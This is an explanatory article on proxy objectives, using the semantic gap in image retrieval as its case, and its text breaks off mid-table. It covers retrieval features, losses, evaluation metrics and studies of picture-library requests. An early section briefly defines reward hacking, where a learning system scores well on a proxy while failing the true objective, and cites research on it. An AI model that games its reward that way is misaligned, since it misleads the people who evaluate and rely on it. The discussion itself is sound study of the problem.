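# Proxy objectives in learning systems, with the semantic gap in image retrieval as a case

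## What are a proxy objective and the semantic gap?

A proxy objective is a measurable signal that engineers optimise, or use to score a system, in place of what people want from it. For example, a search engine company wants to return useful results, but it counts clicks instead. Machine learning uses proxies because a training procedure needs a number to raise or lower, and nobody has a number for usefulness.

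Content-based image retrieval, a field that took shape in the 1990s, tries to find pictures by what is in them rather than by their captions. Computers could compare colours and textures, but users were looking for a sunset or a sad face. Smeulders, Worring and colleagues (2000) called this mismatch the semantic gap. In *Content-Based Image Retrieval at the End of the Early Years*, they reviewed 200 references and blamed most of the disappointment with early systems on a failure to recognise the gap.

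### True objective, proxy and proxy gap

The true objective is what the people concerned want from the system, whether or not anyone can write it down. The proxy is the signal used in its place. The proxy gap is the difference between success on the proxy and success on the true objective. If a retrieval system returns ten pictures that all score as near-perfect matches but the user wants only two, the proxy gap on that search is wide.

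Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a numerical reward which actions to take, write the true reward as $R^*$ and the proxy as $\hat{R}$. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines a gap for each situation $s$ and action $a$,

$$\Delta(s,a) = \hat{R}(s,a) - R^*(s,a),$$

and then averages the absolute size of $\Delta$ over the situations and actions that the trained system actually meets. The averaging matters. A proxy can be wildly wrong about situations that never come up and do no harm there. If the system starts to behave differently, it meets different situations, and the average moves even though $\hat{R}$ and $R^*$ have stayed the same.

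*Correlated Proxies* (2024) requires a proxy to correlate with the true reward over the situations and actions that some existing baseline behaviour produces. Every proxy is therefore informative under that behaviour, but it may not remain so once a system optimises it.

Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy in ways that fail the true objective. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy score can never lower the expected true score. This is a strict standard, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that knowing a proxy is hackable is not enough to tell whether a particular trained system will be helpful, harmful or disastrous. Showing how much damage a gap does therefore requires separate evidence from showing that the gap exists.

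Designers write some proxies by hand, such as the points in a game or a rule for how close two colours are. Engineers produce others by fitting a model to human judgements and using the model's output as the score. *Correlated Proxies* treats the two alike, since either is often only a stand-in for what the designer meant. They go wrong differently, though, because anyone can read a written rule and object to it, while a learned proxy inherits noise and inconsistency from the human feedback and may make mistakes where nobody thought to look.

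A proxy that drives training also has two parts, a loss and a choice of data. The loss is the formula that turns errors into a penalty. Barz and Denzler (2020), in *Content-based Image Retrieval and the Semantic Gap in the Deep Learning Era*, describe how Gordo and colleagues trained a neural network for retrieval on a curated set of photographs of famous landmarks. They used the triplet loss, which takes three pictures at a time: an anchor $a$, a picture $p$ that belongs with it and a picture $n$ that does not. With $d$ for the distance between two pictures as the network represents them, and $m$ for a fixed margin, the penalty is

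$$\max\bigl(0,\; d(a,p) - d(a,n) + m\bigr).$$

The loss falls to zero once the matching pair is closer together than the non-matching pair by at least $m$. The network learns to turn each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that pictures of the same landmark have embeddings that are close together.

Nothing in that formula refers to landmarks. They came in with the data, when somebody decided to match photographs that show the same building. If the same photographs had been matched by weather, the same loss would have pulled a foggy Notre-Dame towards a foggy Big Ben. The objective therefore depends on both the loss and how the photographs are matched, and judging whether it is right requires examining both.

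### How a retrieval system ranks pictures

A retrieval system computes a list of numbers $F$, called features, from each picture and compares these lists instead of the pictures themselves. Given a query $q$, it computes the similarity $s(F_q, F_d)$ for each picture $d$ in the collection and sorts the collection by the result. Smeulders and colleagues note that designers commonly make $s$ a decreasing function of some distance between the two lists.

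The colour histogram is a simple and very influential feature. Swain and Ballard (1991), in *Color Indexing*, wanted a robot to recognise familiar objects fast. They divided the range of possible colours into bins and counted how many pixels of a picture fall into each. To compare a picture $I$ with a stored model $M$, they used what they called histogram intersection:

$$H(I,M) = \frac{\sum_j \min(I_j, M_j)}{\sum_j M_j}.$$

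The score is the share of the model's pixels that can each be paired with a pixel of the same colour in the picture. It worked well for its purpose. When Swain and Ballard matched 32 images against a database of 66 objects, the right object ranked first 29 times and second the other three times.

Now suppose that somebody uses the same method to look for sunsets. Let every picture have 100 pixels and let there be only four bins. The query is a photograph of the sun going down over the sea, and the collection holds an orange on a dark table and another sunset, under a sky that is still mostly blue. (The counts are invented for illustration.)

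| Picture | Orange | Yellow | Near-black | Blue | Match with query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query: sunset over the sea | 50 | 15 | 30 | 5 | 1.00 |
| An orange on a dark table | 55 | 10 | 35 | 0 | 0.90 |
| A second sunset, blue sky | 15 | 5 | 30 | 50 | 0.55 |

For the fruit, the smaller count in each bin is 50, 10, 30 and 0, which add up to 90 out of 100. For the second sunset it is 15, 5, 30 and 5, which add up to 55, so the system ranks the fruit first. The system is working as designed and every count is correct, but the histogram doesn't record where the colours are. If the query's pixels were shuffled, the resulting noise would still match the original at 1.00.

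How much this matters depends on what the collection contains and how large it is. In a collection without fruit, a search by colour might find sunsets perfectly well. Smeulders and colleagues observe that a search for a sunset may only require finding a large orange disc near the middle of the picture. A search for a lamp is harder because lamps come in so many designs, though it sounds no harder to a lay person. According to experiments cited by Smeulders and colleagues, a 64-bin histogram can tell enough pictures apart only in collections of up to about 25,000 images, under reasonable conditions.

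### How researchers score the ranking

To score a system, researchers first need to know which pictures it ought to have found. They ask human subjects, who divide the collection for a query into a relevant set $R_q$ and the rest. If the system returns the set $A_q$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A_q \cap R_q|}{|A_q|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A_q \cap R_q|}{|R_q|}.$$

Precision is the fraction of returned pictures that are relevant, and recall is the fraction of relevant pictures that the system returned. Neither measure takes account of order within the returned set, and most systems return a ranked list. Average precision deals with that. Go down the list, note the precision so far at each relevant picture, add these values up and divide by the number of relevant pictures:

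$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{|R_q|}\sum_{k} P(k)\,\mathrm{rel}(k),$$

where $P(k)$ is the precision among the first $k$ results and $\mathrm{rel}(k)$ is 1 if result $k$ is relevant and 0 if not. Three relevant pictures at ranks 1, 3 and 6 give $(1 + 2/3 + 1/2)/3 \approx 0.72$. In the sunset example the only relevant picture comes second, so the average precision is 0.5. Mean average precision, usually shortened to mAP, is the mean of this number over many queries.

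Barz and Denzler call average precision the most important metric for retrieval methods, but systems like the landmark network do not optimise it. Average precision depends on the order of the results, which a tiny change in the features usually leaves unchanged, so there is usually no gradient to guide training. The triplet loss is easier to optimise and raised average precision impressively, but Barz and Denzler describe it as a proxy objective.

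The loss stands in for average precision, average precision depends on which images the judges marked relevant, and the judges stand in for the system's future users. The judges are less reliable than they seem. Smeulders and colleagues argue that people's judgments of relevance are fairly stable for text, where they connect closely with the words on the page, but much less stable for pictures without accompanying words, which allow more interpretations. Research has concentrated on tasks whose scores are easier to trust. Barz and Denzler report that finding more pictures of the same object, where the right answer is clear, has been studied far more than finding pictures with the same meaning.

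### The semantic gap and the sensory gap

Smeulders and colleagues define the semantic gap as the mismatch between the information that one can extract from the visual data and "the interpretation that ...".

Because the definition's closing phrase includes the user and the situation, one picture has many meanings, and which of them applies depends on who is searching and why. Barz and Denzler's example is a painting by Georg Achen of a woman at a window in an old castle. Someone could use it to search for period interiors, daydreaming, or melancholy, and each would be a correct reading of the painting. If a set designer and a magazine editor both submit it as a query, they get the same list, because the function $s(F_q, F_d)$ takes only the two pictures as input. Better features would change the list, but in the same way for both of them.

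A wide semantic gap does not always produce a wide proxy gap. Colour counts contain no information about evening or the sun, but they may still rank sunset pictures first in a collection without oranges. They become less reliable when colour no longer matches meaning, as when the collection includes pictures of oranges.

Smeulders and colleagues distinguish the semantic gap from the sensory gap, which lies between an object in the world and the information in a description computed from a recording of it. In the sensory gap, information is lost before anyone interprets the image. Two different solid objects can produce identical flat images. Lighting, viewpoint and clutter also affect the image in ways unrelated to the object, and another object may hide the part that would have told the two apart. Engineers respond with invariant features, which are numbers that stay the same when, for example,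 the illumination changes. But the more kinds of variation a feature is invariant to, the fewer objects the system can tell apart, until it cannot distinguish them at all.

Smeulders and colleagues hold that only the user can specify the right amount of invariance, because it is part of the user's intention. For example, someone matching a fabric wants the effect of evening light removed, while a photographer collecting examples of evening light wants it kept.

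### Domains and kinds of search

Both gaps vary with the kind of images involved. In the review's terms, images in a narrow domain vary in limited and predictable ways in every relevant aspect of their appearance. Examples are lithographs recorded from the front under white light and frontal views of faces against a clear background. Images in a broad domain vary unpredictably and without limit, even when they mean the same thing. The broadest domain available in 2000 was the set of images on the internet. The semantic gap is generally wide in broad domains and smaller in narrow ones, where designers can build in what they know about the subject.

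Barz and Denzler place three later tasks along this scale. Duplicate retrieval means finding altered copies of one photograph. It has almost no semantic gap, because a list of alterations to ignore, such as cropping or rotation, is enough. Instance retrieval means finding pictures of the same person or building, which can still be done by matching fine visual detail. Semantic retrieval means finding pictures in the same category as the query, where a category may be anything a user can think of. A high score on an instance task, such as finding landmarks, is therefore weak evidence that a system can handle a semantic one, such as finding pictures that share a mood.

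People also search for different reasons. Smeulders and colleagues take over a classification from Cox and colleagues, who built an early retrieval system called PicHunter:

- In target search the user wants one specific image, or another image of the same object, as with stamps or art catalogues.
- In category search any good representative of a class will do. Trademark collections are a typical case.
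- In search by association the user begins with no specific aim beyond finding something interesting, and refines the search along the way.

The review adds that these do not cover every case. One study of journalists found five search patterns, including looking for a picture to fill a space and choosing it only for its looks.

The reviewers judge that search by association suffers most from the semantic gap. It also fits the definitions above poorly, because precision and recall assume that a set of relevant images exists before the search begins. Someone browsing has no such set yet and may form a preference only after seeing the images. The search therefore partly determines the true objective, and a benchmark with fixed answers cannot properly measure success at it.

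### Three answers

People who want to close the gap disagree about where the missing information is. Some think it is in the picture, so better features would be enough. In *Image Retrieval*, Santini traces this assumption to traditional computer vision, which supposed that one could in principle extract meaning from image data and represent it in symbols or numbers. The sunset example fits this view, since shape and texture would distinguish fruit from sky and both are in the pixels.

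Another answer is that the user has the information, so better feedback is enough. The user marks some results as relevant, the system adjusts its next search, and this repeats until the list is right. Smeulders and colleagues lean toward this view. They see the challenge in a broad domain as fitting the search engine to the narrow domain the user has in mind, through specification, examples and interaction, though they also expected learning from large data sets to be inevitable. Achen's painting fits this view, because examining it can't reveal which visitor is the set designer.

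The remaining answer is that some gap always persists, because the system learns from a signal that stands in for what people want, even when that signal is a user's mark on a picture. A weak version of this claim is nearly trivial, since no finite number of marks settles every future search. The stronger version worth testing is that the gap stays large enough for users to notice, or that it grows when a system optimises the proxy hard.

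## Which parts of the gap could better features or better feedback close in principle?

How much better features narrow the gap can depend on whether better feedback is already in place, and vice versa, so their separate contributions may not add up to their combined effect. Some errors remain even with both.

### Splitting the error

Suppose a system has to guess whether a candidate image $x$ is relevant to a query. Let $r$ be 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. Relevance depends on $x$ and on the user's intent. The system computes features $f$ from $x$, and it may also have feedback $h$, such as the user's marks on earlier results. Its guess is a number between 0 and 1, and the penalty is the squared difference between the guess and $r$.

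The best guess from the features is $E[r\mid f]$, the average relevance over all cases that look the same to the system. With the whole image the best guess would be $E[r\mid x]$, and with feedback as well it would be $E[r\mid x,h]$. By the law of total variance, the expected error with less information equals the expected error with more information plus the average squared distance between the two best guesses. Applying this once to go from $f$ to $x$, and again to add $h$, gives

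$$
\begin{aligned}
E\bigl[(r-E[r\mid f])^2\bigr] \;=\;& \underbrace{E\bigl[(E[r\mid x]-E[r\mid f])^2\bigr]}_{\text{feature loss}} \\
&+ \underbrace{E\bigl[(E[r\mid x,h]-E[r\mid x])^2\bigr]}_{\text{missing intent}} \\
&+ \underbrace{E\bigl[(r-E[r\mid x,h])^2\bigr]}_{\text{remainder}}.
\end{aligned}
$$

Feature loss is the error caused by the information that $f$ discards from $x$. Missing intent is the error that would remain with the full image but that the feedback would remove. The remainder is the error that neither the image nor the feedback would remove.

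The split derived here follows from a textbook identity and is not a finding of the retrieval literature. It applies to prediction on a fixed distribution, where the mix of pictures and users stays the same after any improvement. It doesn't cover optimisation, where a system picks its highest-scoring pictures and so tends to pick pictures it has overestimated. The formula also assumes ideal guesses, made with perfect knowledge of how images, feedback and relevance are related, so a real system with every pixel and every mark would still do worse than the remainder suggests.

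### An example with two remedies

Suppose a candidate has a 1/2 chance of matching the query in theme and, independently, a 1/2 chance of matching it in colour. Half of the users want a picture with the same theme, and half want one with the same colours.

The first case is a system that has only colour features and knows nothing about the user. If the colours match, the picture suits everyone who wants matching colours and half of those who want a matching theme, so the best guess is 3/4. If they don't match, the best guess is 1/4. The expected squared error is $3/4 \times 1/4 = 3/16$ in both cases.

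Full features also show the theme. The system makes no error on pictures that match in both respects, which suit every user, or on pictures that match in neither, which suit none. The other half of the candidates match in exactly one respect and suit half of the users. For these, the best guess is 1/2 and the expected error is 1/4, so the average error over all candidates is 2/16.

With colour features and the user's intent, the system makes no errors for users who want colour. For users who want theme, it can only predict 1/2, which gives an error of 1/4, so the average error is again 2/16. With full features and known intent, the error is zero.

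| Expected squared error | Intent unknown | Intent known |
|---|---|---|
| Colour features | 3/16 | 2/16 |
| Full features | 2/16 | 0 |

Better features or better feedback alone removes 1/16, but both together remove 3/16. Feedback that a user wants a theme doesn't help a system that can't detect themes, and without that feedback, a system that can detect them still has to guess whether the user cares.

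The formula assigns 1/16 to feature loss and 2/16 to missing intent only because it adds features before feedback. In the opposite order, feedback would account for 1/16 and features for 2/16. An experiment will therefore tend to undervalue feedback if the system has poor features, and to undervalue features if users aren't asked what they want.

The remainder is zero in this example, but a small change makes it large. The users who wanted a theme now want a photograph taken in 1951. Half of the candidates date from that year, but nothing in the images shows which. Colour features alone again leave an error of 3/16, and full features don't help. Known intent reduces the error to 2/16, and better features don't reduce it further. The remainder is now two thirds of the original error, and the only way to remove it is to get the date from another source.

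### What people ask picture libraries for

So it matters whether real searches are more like the search for a theme or the search for a date. Enser, Sandom and colleagues at the universities of Brighton and Southampton collected evidence on this from working picture libraries. *The Reality of the Semantic Gap in Image Retrieval* (2006) reports on 492 requests to 17 collections, along with 1,058 images and their catalogue records. The collections included Birmingham's central library, the BBC's stills archive, the Wellcome medical picture library and the Kennel Club's pictures of dogs and dog shows.

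The researchers broke each request into facets, the kinds of thing a request can specify. One person wanted the Trinity Church in Paris between 1930 and 1980, where the composer Messiaen was the organist. That request specifies a named building, a place, a period and a piece of context. The table gives counts for some of the facets. One request can appear in several rows, so the rows don't add up to the number of requests.

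| Facet | Requests (of 492) | Image records (of 1,058) |
|---|---|---|
| A uniquely named person or thing | 111 | 237 |
| A class of object, such as policeman or fir tree | 89 | 637 |
| A date, year, decade or century | 66 | 170 |
| A named place | 60 | 197 |
| A topic | 40 | 407 |
| An activity, such as dancing | 34 | 252 |
| An abstract meaning or mood | 15 | 122 |

Very few people asked for images of melancholy or happiness, though these concepts illustrate the semantic gap well. People mostly wanted images of particular things, often at particular times and places. Hare, Lewis and colleagues, from the same group, add in *Mind the Gap* that requests for colours, textures and other primitive features are very rare in their experience.

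They also divide the semantic gap into two parts, one between features and the names of objects, and the other between those names and the full meaning of the scene. A system might identify people and buildings in a photograph without recognising that it shows a demonstration involving police and students. They observe that most research focused on naming objects, while most requests concerned the full meaning.

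### How much intent is missing?

Only six of the 492 requests included an example picture, though Enser and colleagues describe query by example as the most popular approach in content-based retrieval. Nearly everyone used words, which convey intent that a picture leaves out. One person wanted a very cute dog, preferably a mongrel. Another wanted images to show that irresponsible parents still buy dogs as presents for their children. A photograph of a puppy with a ribbon round its neck could suit both requests. Used as a query, it would reveal no more about the searcher than Achen's painting does, but a librarian who read the written request would know at once what the person wanted.

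How much of the user's intent is missing therefore depends partly on how the system takes queries. Before the user has marked any results, a lot is missing when the query is a picture and less when it is a sentence, though none of these studies measured the difference. Even a sentence can leave some intent unstated. In *Providing Subject Access to Images*, Collins (1998) reports a picture librarian's observation that patrons ask for "grabbers" and then go through the images to see which one works.

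A stored profile of the user would not settle it either. *Automatic Annotation of Images from the Practitioner Perspective* (Enser, Sandom and Lewis, 2005) points out that a picture can mean different things to the same person at different times. Feedback therefore has to be about the current search, since feedback from an earlier one may reflect a different intent.

### Facts that are not in the picture

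The same paper describes what it calls the visibility limitation. Software that labels images automatically can only use words for visible things, but many requests concern the significance of what the picture shows. People asked for Prince Charles's first public engagement, the first Wembley cup final and the first microscope. A photograph of a football match may show the crowd, players and stadium, but it won't show that the match was the first final played there.

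The 2006 counts don't give the share of requests that depend on such facts, because the facets overlap and don't separate visible facts from invisible ones. Dates come closest to being purely invisible, and 66 requests, or roughly one in seven, specified one. Even dates can leave visible traces. Someone who knows uniforms could partly check by eye whether an image meets a request for New York police in summer, in caps, in the 1950s or 1960s.

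An earlier study of film archives, which Hare and colleagues cite, gives a much higher figure. In that study, 68% of requests included at least one uniquely defined facet, such as Stirling Moss winning a particular trophy at Brands Hatch on 30 August 1968. But some unique facets can be recognised from the image alone. Anyone who knows what the Taj Mahal looks like can find it in a photograph, so the share of requests that pixels can't answer is probably well below 68%.

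Names are hard to place in the split because they depend on what the system has already learned. $E[r\mid x]$ is the prediction of an ideal predictor, which can recognise Churchill's face, so its success on a request for Churchill depends only on the features. But a system that has never been given a labelled picture of him can't produce his name, however detailed the image is. The 111 requests for named people and things therefore don't belong permanently to the remainder, since the number a system can answer depends on how many names it has had the chance to learn.

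*Facing the reality of semantic image retrieval* (Enser, Sandom and colleagues, 2007) concludes that the techniques of the day interpreted only visible features, and only in generic terms, such as "building" rather than "Taj Mahal". Better-informed features could make the labels more specific, but they could not recover a fact that left no trace in the image.

In an independent check, Collins analysed requests at two historical photograph collections in North Carolina and found that generic subject terms were the most common, followed by time and place. In her view, pictures alone could never answer a request such as "cotton mill workers, turn of the century", because the date, place or event is often not in the image. Yet she cites an estimate from the National Library of Medicine that a third to a half of the requests to its picture collection described the wanted image by its visual components.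 Features could in principle answer many of those requests.

The size of the remainder thus varies with the collection and its users. The British project studied managed collections, drew mostly on publishers and excluded ordinary web searches. People who write to a historical archive may ask for names and dates because they presumably expect it to have captions. Someone looking through holiday photographs on a phone will ask for other things, so neither the one-in-seven figure nor the 68% figure applies to that kind of search.

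### Pavlidis on features and context

Pavlidis came to the subject after one of his dogs died in 2005 and his wife asked him to find every picture of the dog for an album. He had several thousand photographs on his computer but had labelled very few. He found only three retrieval systems he could try online, and all three gave poor results. In *Limitations of Content-based Image Retrieval* (2008), he asks why methods that looked good in print did badly on a task like his.

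This search failed almost entirely because of feature loss, since the intent was clear and the dog was visible in the pictures. Pavlidis wrote a simple program from published methods and gave it a photograph of the dog, a brightened copy of that photograph and a different picture. Two sets of features placed the brightened copy closer to the different picture than to the original. With one set, its distance was 0 from the different picture and 25 from the original. With the other, the distances were 23 and 42.

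Pavlidis's explanation is that features map many images to the same numbers. An image with $A$ pixels and $L$ possible levels per pixel can take $L^A$ forms, but there are fewer than $A^L$ possible histograms. In the sunset example, 100 pixels and four colours allow $4^{100}$ pictures, or about $10^{60}$, but only 176,851 histograms. Nearly all of those pictures are meaningless noise, so the count doesn't prove that real photographs share histograms. Pavlidis claims that such collisions are rare in a test collection of a few thousand pictures and become likely as the collection grows. He compares the problem to searching text by the first three letters of each word. Searching for "app" finds apples well enough in a folder of articles about food, but elsewhere it also returns apparel and applications. A small benchmark may therefore understate how much information the features lose.

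Pavlidis also complains that systems ignore context. He prints one sentence about facilities for the mentally ill and another about the New York Jets winning Superbowl III, in a typeface that makes "ill" and "III" look identical. Readers take the same three strokes as a word in one sentence and a numeral in the other, and they rarely notice. He thinks such cases are even more common in pictures, and concludes that a system must consider the whole composition as well as its parts.

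In his example the context is on the page, so features of the whole image could capture it. Other kinds of context are harder to obtain. The searcher's purpose has to come from the searcher, and the fact that this was the first final at Wembley has to come from historical knowledge. The remedy depends on which kind of context a system lacks, so a general call for more context doesn't identify one. Pavlidis advises working on specific applications for now, where designers know much of the context in advance and can build it in.

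### Would captions answer these cases?

If a fact is missing from the image, someone can add it in a caption. In the example with the photographs from 1951, a caption giving the year reduces the error with colour features from 3/16 to 2/16 when intent is unknown, and to zero when it is known. The caption has the same effect as full features did when users wanted a theme.

Real captions sometimes work just as well. In *Surveying the Reality of Semantic Image Retrieval*, Enser, Sandom and Lewis (2005) pair requests with the records that answered them. A request for a photo of a 1950s fridge was answered with a picture called "Roomy Fridge", whose record gave the date as circa 1952 and the model as an English Electric 76A. In the companion paper on annotation, a request for Roger Bannister breaking the tape led to a record explaining that he was the first person to run a mile in under four minutes.

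In that companion paper, Enser and colleagues argue that however good visual analysis becomes, somebody must at some point have supplied the name or the significance in words. This is right, but the words needn't be attached to the particular image being retrieved. A system that has learned from captioned photographs of Bannister's race might recognise another photograph of it that has no caption. For an unknown woman in an undated street, there may be no words anywhere, and then neither features nor captions will help.

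Captions also have to match what people type. In the 2006 study, 18% of the images retrieved for subject requests had none of the requested terms in their records, or no subject description at all, and 29% matched only after someone had modified the search terms. A plain text search would have missed many of the pictures that the libraries supplied. These figures probably overstate how well captions work, because they exclude relevant pictures that nobody found due to bad records.

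Librarians often made the connection between a request and a picture themselves. A request about the weakening of the heart on long space flights led to a diagram titled "Heart block", whose record didn't mention space. A request for a British Rail poster from about 1955 led to one that the catalogue dated to 1949. In both cases the user had said what they wanted and the record described the picture. But matching them took medical knowledge in the first case and a judgement that 1949 was close enough in the second, which a text search would have lacked.

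Describing images is also expensive. Enser and colleagues estimated a cost of 50 to 100 dollars per image at the level of detail typical of a Getty archive. The Kennel Club had about 60,000 images, of which some 7,000 were digitised and 3,000 had descriptive records, and it expected another 4,000 to 8,000 after every Crufts dog show. At those prices, describing one year's new images would cost between 200,000 and 800,000 dollars. Even the existing records had errors and inconsistencies that would cause searches to miss images, such as "Dalmation" for Dalmatian, or Alsatian in one place and German Shepherd Dog in another.

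Pavlidis gives the example of President Clinton's impeachment, when reporters wanted pictures of him with Monica Lewinsky. Nobody had a reason to put her name on those pictures when they were taken, and cataloguers couldn't have known that she would become important, however large their budget. Matching faces against one known photograph of her could have found the pictures by using information in the pixels that the captions lacked.

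The same is true of things that people don't want to see. Requests in the studies include George V's coronation without the procession or any royals, and dramatic Grand Prix shots with no crash. Enser and colleagues call this possibly the worst case for automatic annotation. Captions also handle it badly, since cataloguers seldom list what is absent beyond stock phrases like "no people". But the absence of a crash is a fact about the image, so under the split it is feature loss, and a system that reliably detected crashes could exclude those images.

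Captions that include many related concepts can help some searches and mislead others. *Semantic Facets* (Hare, Lewis and colleagues, 2007) examined nearly 17,000 images from the Victoria and Albert Museum in London, each with between 0 and 136 keywords. Almost a tenth of the vocabulary consisted of related concepts that were not visible. The record for the Great Bed of Ware, photographed empty, includes "Twelfth Night", "inn", "secrecy" and "sleeping". Such keywords are a great help to someone illustrating an article on Shakespeare, but they also return the empty bed to someone who wants a picture of a person asleep.

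A caption is another proxy, because it records a cataloguer's guess at what later users will care about. *Practice architectures for bridging the semantic gap in museum documentation* (2024) studies National Museums Scotland through interviews and a workshop with staff. It describes a persistent and widespread disconnect between how people search online collections and how staff apply metadata, and calls this the semantic gap, although both sides consist of words.

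## How far have better image features closed the gap?

Better features have made it routine to find another photograph of the same building, and much easier to find a picture that fits a short description. They have helped less with queries that depend on how the things in a picture relate to each other. In the split derived earlier, better features reduce only the feature loss, so they can't supply an intent the user never stated.

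### Colour, texture and visual words

The first features summarised colour and texture over a whole picture or a large region of it. Like the histogram in the sunset example, they work when a visual pattern happens to coincide with a meaning. For example, Smeulders and colleagues note that certain shades of blue in the upper part of a picture help separate outdoor scenes from the rest.

In 2003 Sivic and Zisserman wanted to find every appearance of an object in a video, and they borrowed a method from text search. Barz and Denzler describe how it works:

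1. The system finds distinctive points in a picture and describes the small patch around each one with a list of numbers.
2. It sorts the patches into clusters of similar ones. Each cluster counts as a "visual word".
3. It counts how often each visual word occurs in the picture, and gives less weight to words that occur in many pictures.
4. It compares two pictures by the angle between their lists of counts.

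The patch descriptions change little when lighting and viewpoint vary moderately. A system could therefore match the carving over a door in two photographs taken from different sides of the street, which colour counts can't do reliably. Finally, it could check whether the matching points lie in the same arrangement in both pictures.

Replacing a patch with its cluster number discards a lot of detail, and researchers spent much of the next decade recovering it. One method, the Fisher vector, also records how the patches deviate from the centre of their cluster. With a single visual word, it performs about as well as plain counts of 4,000 visual words. But it still describes only patches, and photographs of two different weddings may have hardly any patches in common.

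### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network passes a picture through many layers of learned filters, each working on the output of the one before. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and later ones to more abstract patterns. In 2014 two groups took networks already trained to sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and used the numbers from an inner layer as features. This took almost no engineering and worked surprisingly well. A retrieval system could now use regularities associated with a category, such as what different breeds of dog have in common, because the network had learned them in order to predict the labels.

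On landmark tests, the best hand-designed features could still compete with these borrowed networks. They fell clearly behind only when engineers trained the networks for retrieval, as Gordo and colleagues did with the triplet loss. Performance then depended heavily on the choice of matching pairs. Radenović and colleagues produced pairs without human annotators. They grouped photographs by their visual words, built a three-dimensional model of each landmark and worked out where each camera had stood. Photographs of opposite sides of the same cathedral then counted as non-matching, because no visible detail appears in both. That labelling makes sense for learning to match detail, but a user who asks for pictures of the cathedral would want both sides.

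Other groups changed the loss, replacing the hard sorting in average precision with a smooth approximation and training on that. Barz and Denzler describe this as learning without a proxy objective. Their description fits how the loss relates to average precision, but the labels still record only which photographs show the same landmark.

### The same building or the same concept

Barz and Denzler asked in 2020 whether this progress carried over to searches by meaning. They ran the successive network-based methods on two collections. In Revisited Oxford, the task is to find other photographs of the same Oxford building. MIRFLICKR-25K contains 25,000 photographs from Flickr, each labelled with some of 25 concepts, such as "lake", "sunset", "woman" and "portrait". They used the 3,054 photographs with exactly one label as queries and counted a result as relevant if it shared that label.

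Mean average precision rose steadily from method to method on the buildings but fell slightly on the concepts.

Their explanation is that engineers had tuned the features to fine visual detail. A system needs the exact shape of the windows to tell one college tower from another, but it has to disregard most of that detail to recognise any tower as a tower. The triplet loss treats two different cathedrals as a non-matching pair, just like a cathedral and a car park, so a network can lower its loss by discarding what cathedrals have in common.

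Unclear queries don't explain the flat result. The test did not use a photograph labelled both "woman" and "sunset" as a query, because nobody could tell which of the two the user meant. Excluding such cases removed much of the missing intent and left mainly feature loss. But a picture with only one of the 25 labels can still have several meanings, as with Achen's painting, which might well be labelled only "woman".

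Barz and Denzler's test shows that features got slightly worse at concepts while engineers were improving them for landmarks. They conclude that the semantic gap had grown, but this goes further than the test, which doesn't show that the best features for concepts were worse in 2020 than in 2014. Nobody could rank the systems built for semantic retrieval, because the groups working on it used different data and even different definitions of the task. The test also came a year before the features that changed the field most.

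### Learning from pictures with text

Several of the semantic systems in Barz and Denzler's review used knowledge from outside the picture. Some used a taxonomy of classes, in which a caterpillar is close to a butterfly although the two look nothing alike. DeViSE learned word embeddings from Wikipedia and trained a network to place each picture near the embedding of its class name. Researchers often scored semantic systems by how close their results were to the query in a taxonomy, which gave an advantage to systems trained on one.

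With CLIP, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI dropped the fixed list of classes. They trained it on 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP has one network for pictures and one for text, and both produce embeddings of the same length, so a picture and a sentence can be compared directly.

The training method is called contrastive. Take a batch of $B$ pictures with their texts. The networks compute an embedding $x_i$ for each picture and $t_i$ for each text, scaled to length one. The system then computes the similarity $s$ of every picture with every text, including the $B$ true pairs. The loss for picture $i$ is

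$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\,s(x_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{\,s(x_i,t_j)/\tau}},$$

where the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply differences in similarity count. The fraction is the true text's share of the total, so the loss is small when the true text stands out from the others in the batch. CLIP adds the same loss in the other direction, from texts to pictures. The training program adjusts both networks slightly to lower the total, and then moves on to the next batch.

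In an invented example, a photograph of a sunset has a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption, 0.20 with "an orange on a table" and 0.10 with "two dogs in a garden", and $\tau$ is 0.05. The three exponentials are about 403, 55 and 7, so the true caption's share of their sum is 0.87 and the loss is 0.14. The next adjustment pushes the photograph away from the orange caption about seven times as hard as from the dogs caption, because the orange caption has the larger share. Training therefore makes the largest corrections for the confusions the system is most likely to make, and colour alone would no longer be enough to lower the loss.

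If the batch had included a second sunset captioned "evening over the bay", the loss would have counted that caption as wrong too. Engineers at the Chinese company Tencent dealt with this by excluding near-duplicates from the wrong answers when they trained a family of embedding models for its WeChat service (Zhou, Mei and colleagues, 2026, *WeMM-Embedding*). In a small trial, leaving out this step lowered the average benchmark score from 71.9 to 71.4. The engineers also drew each batch from a single data set, so that the wrong answers resembled the right one. Mixing data sets within a batch lowered the score further, to 68.5.

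A system trained on text that appears with pictures can learn anything people often write there, including names, occasions and moods. It can therefore handle some of the requests for named people and places that the software of 2006 could not, even if nobody has labelled the particular picture.

But the loss only measures whether a text goes with a picture on the internet, which is a proxy for what the picture means. Barz and Denzler point out that people seldom write down what a viewer can see. They expect a web page showing Achen's painting to give its title and the artist's name, but not to mention daydreaming or melancholy. Zhou and colleagues call web text broad but relatively coarse supervision, and note that some of it is factually wrong. They added captions written to describe the picture, and for a smaller, curated collection they had a multimodal language model correct errors and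 remove pairs that didn't match. This makes the proxy less noisy, but what counts as a match then depends partly on another model's judgement.

### Results since CLIP

Scores on the Massive Multimodal Embedding Benchmark (MMEB) show how much has changed. *Spectral Disentanglement and Enhancement* (2026) describes the first version as 36 data sets in four groups: classification, answering questions about pictures, retrieval, and grounding (locating what a phrase refers to). The score is the percentage of cases in which the system ranks a correct answer first. The first three rows below come from *MMEmb-R1* (2026), and the last comes from Zhou and colleagues, who report on a second version that also has 36 image data sets.

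| Model | Classification | Questions | Retrieval | Grounding | All image tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (2021) | 42.8 | 9.1 | 53.0 | 51.8 | 37.8 |
| VLM2Vec-V2 (2025) | 62.9 | 56.3 | 69.5 | 77.3 | 64.9 |
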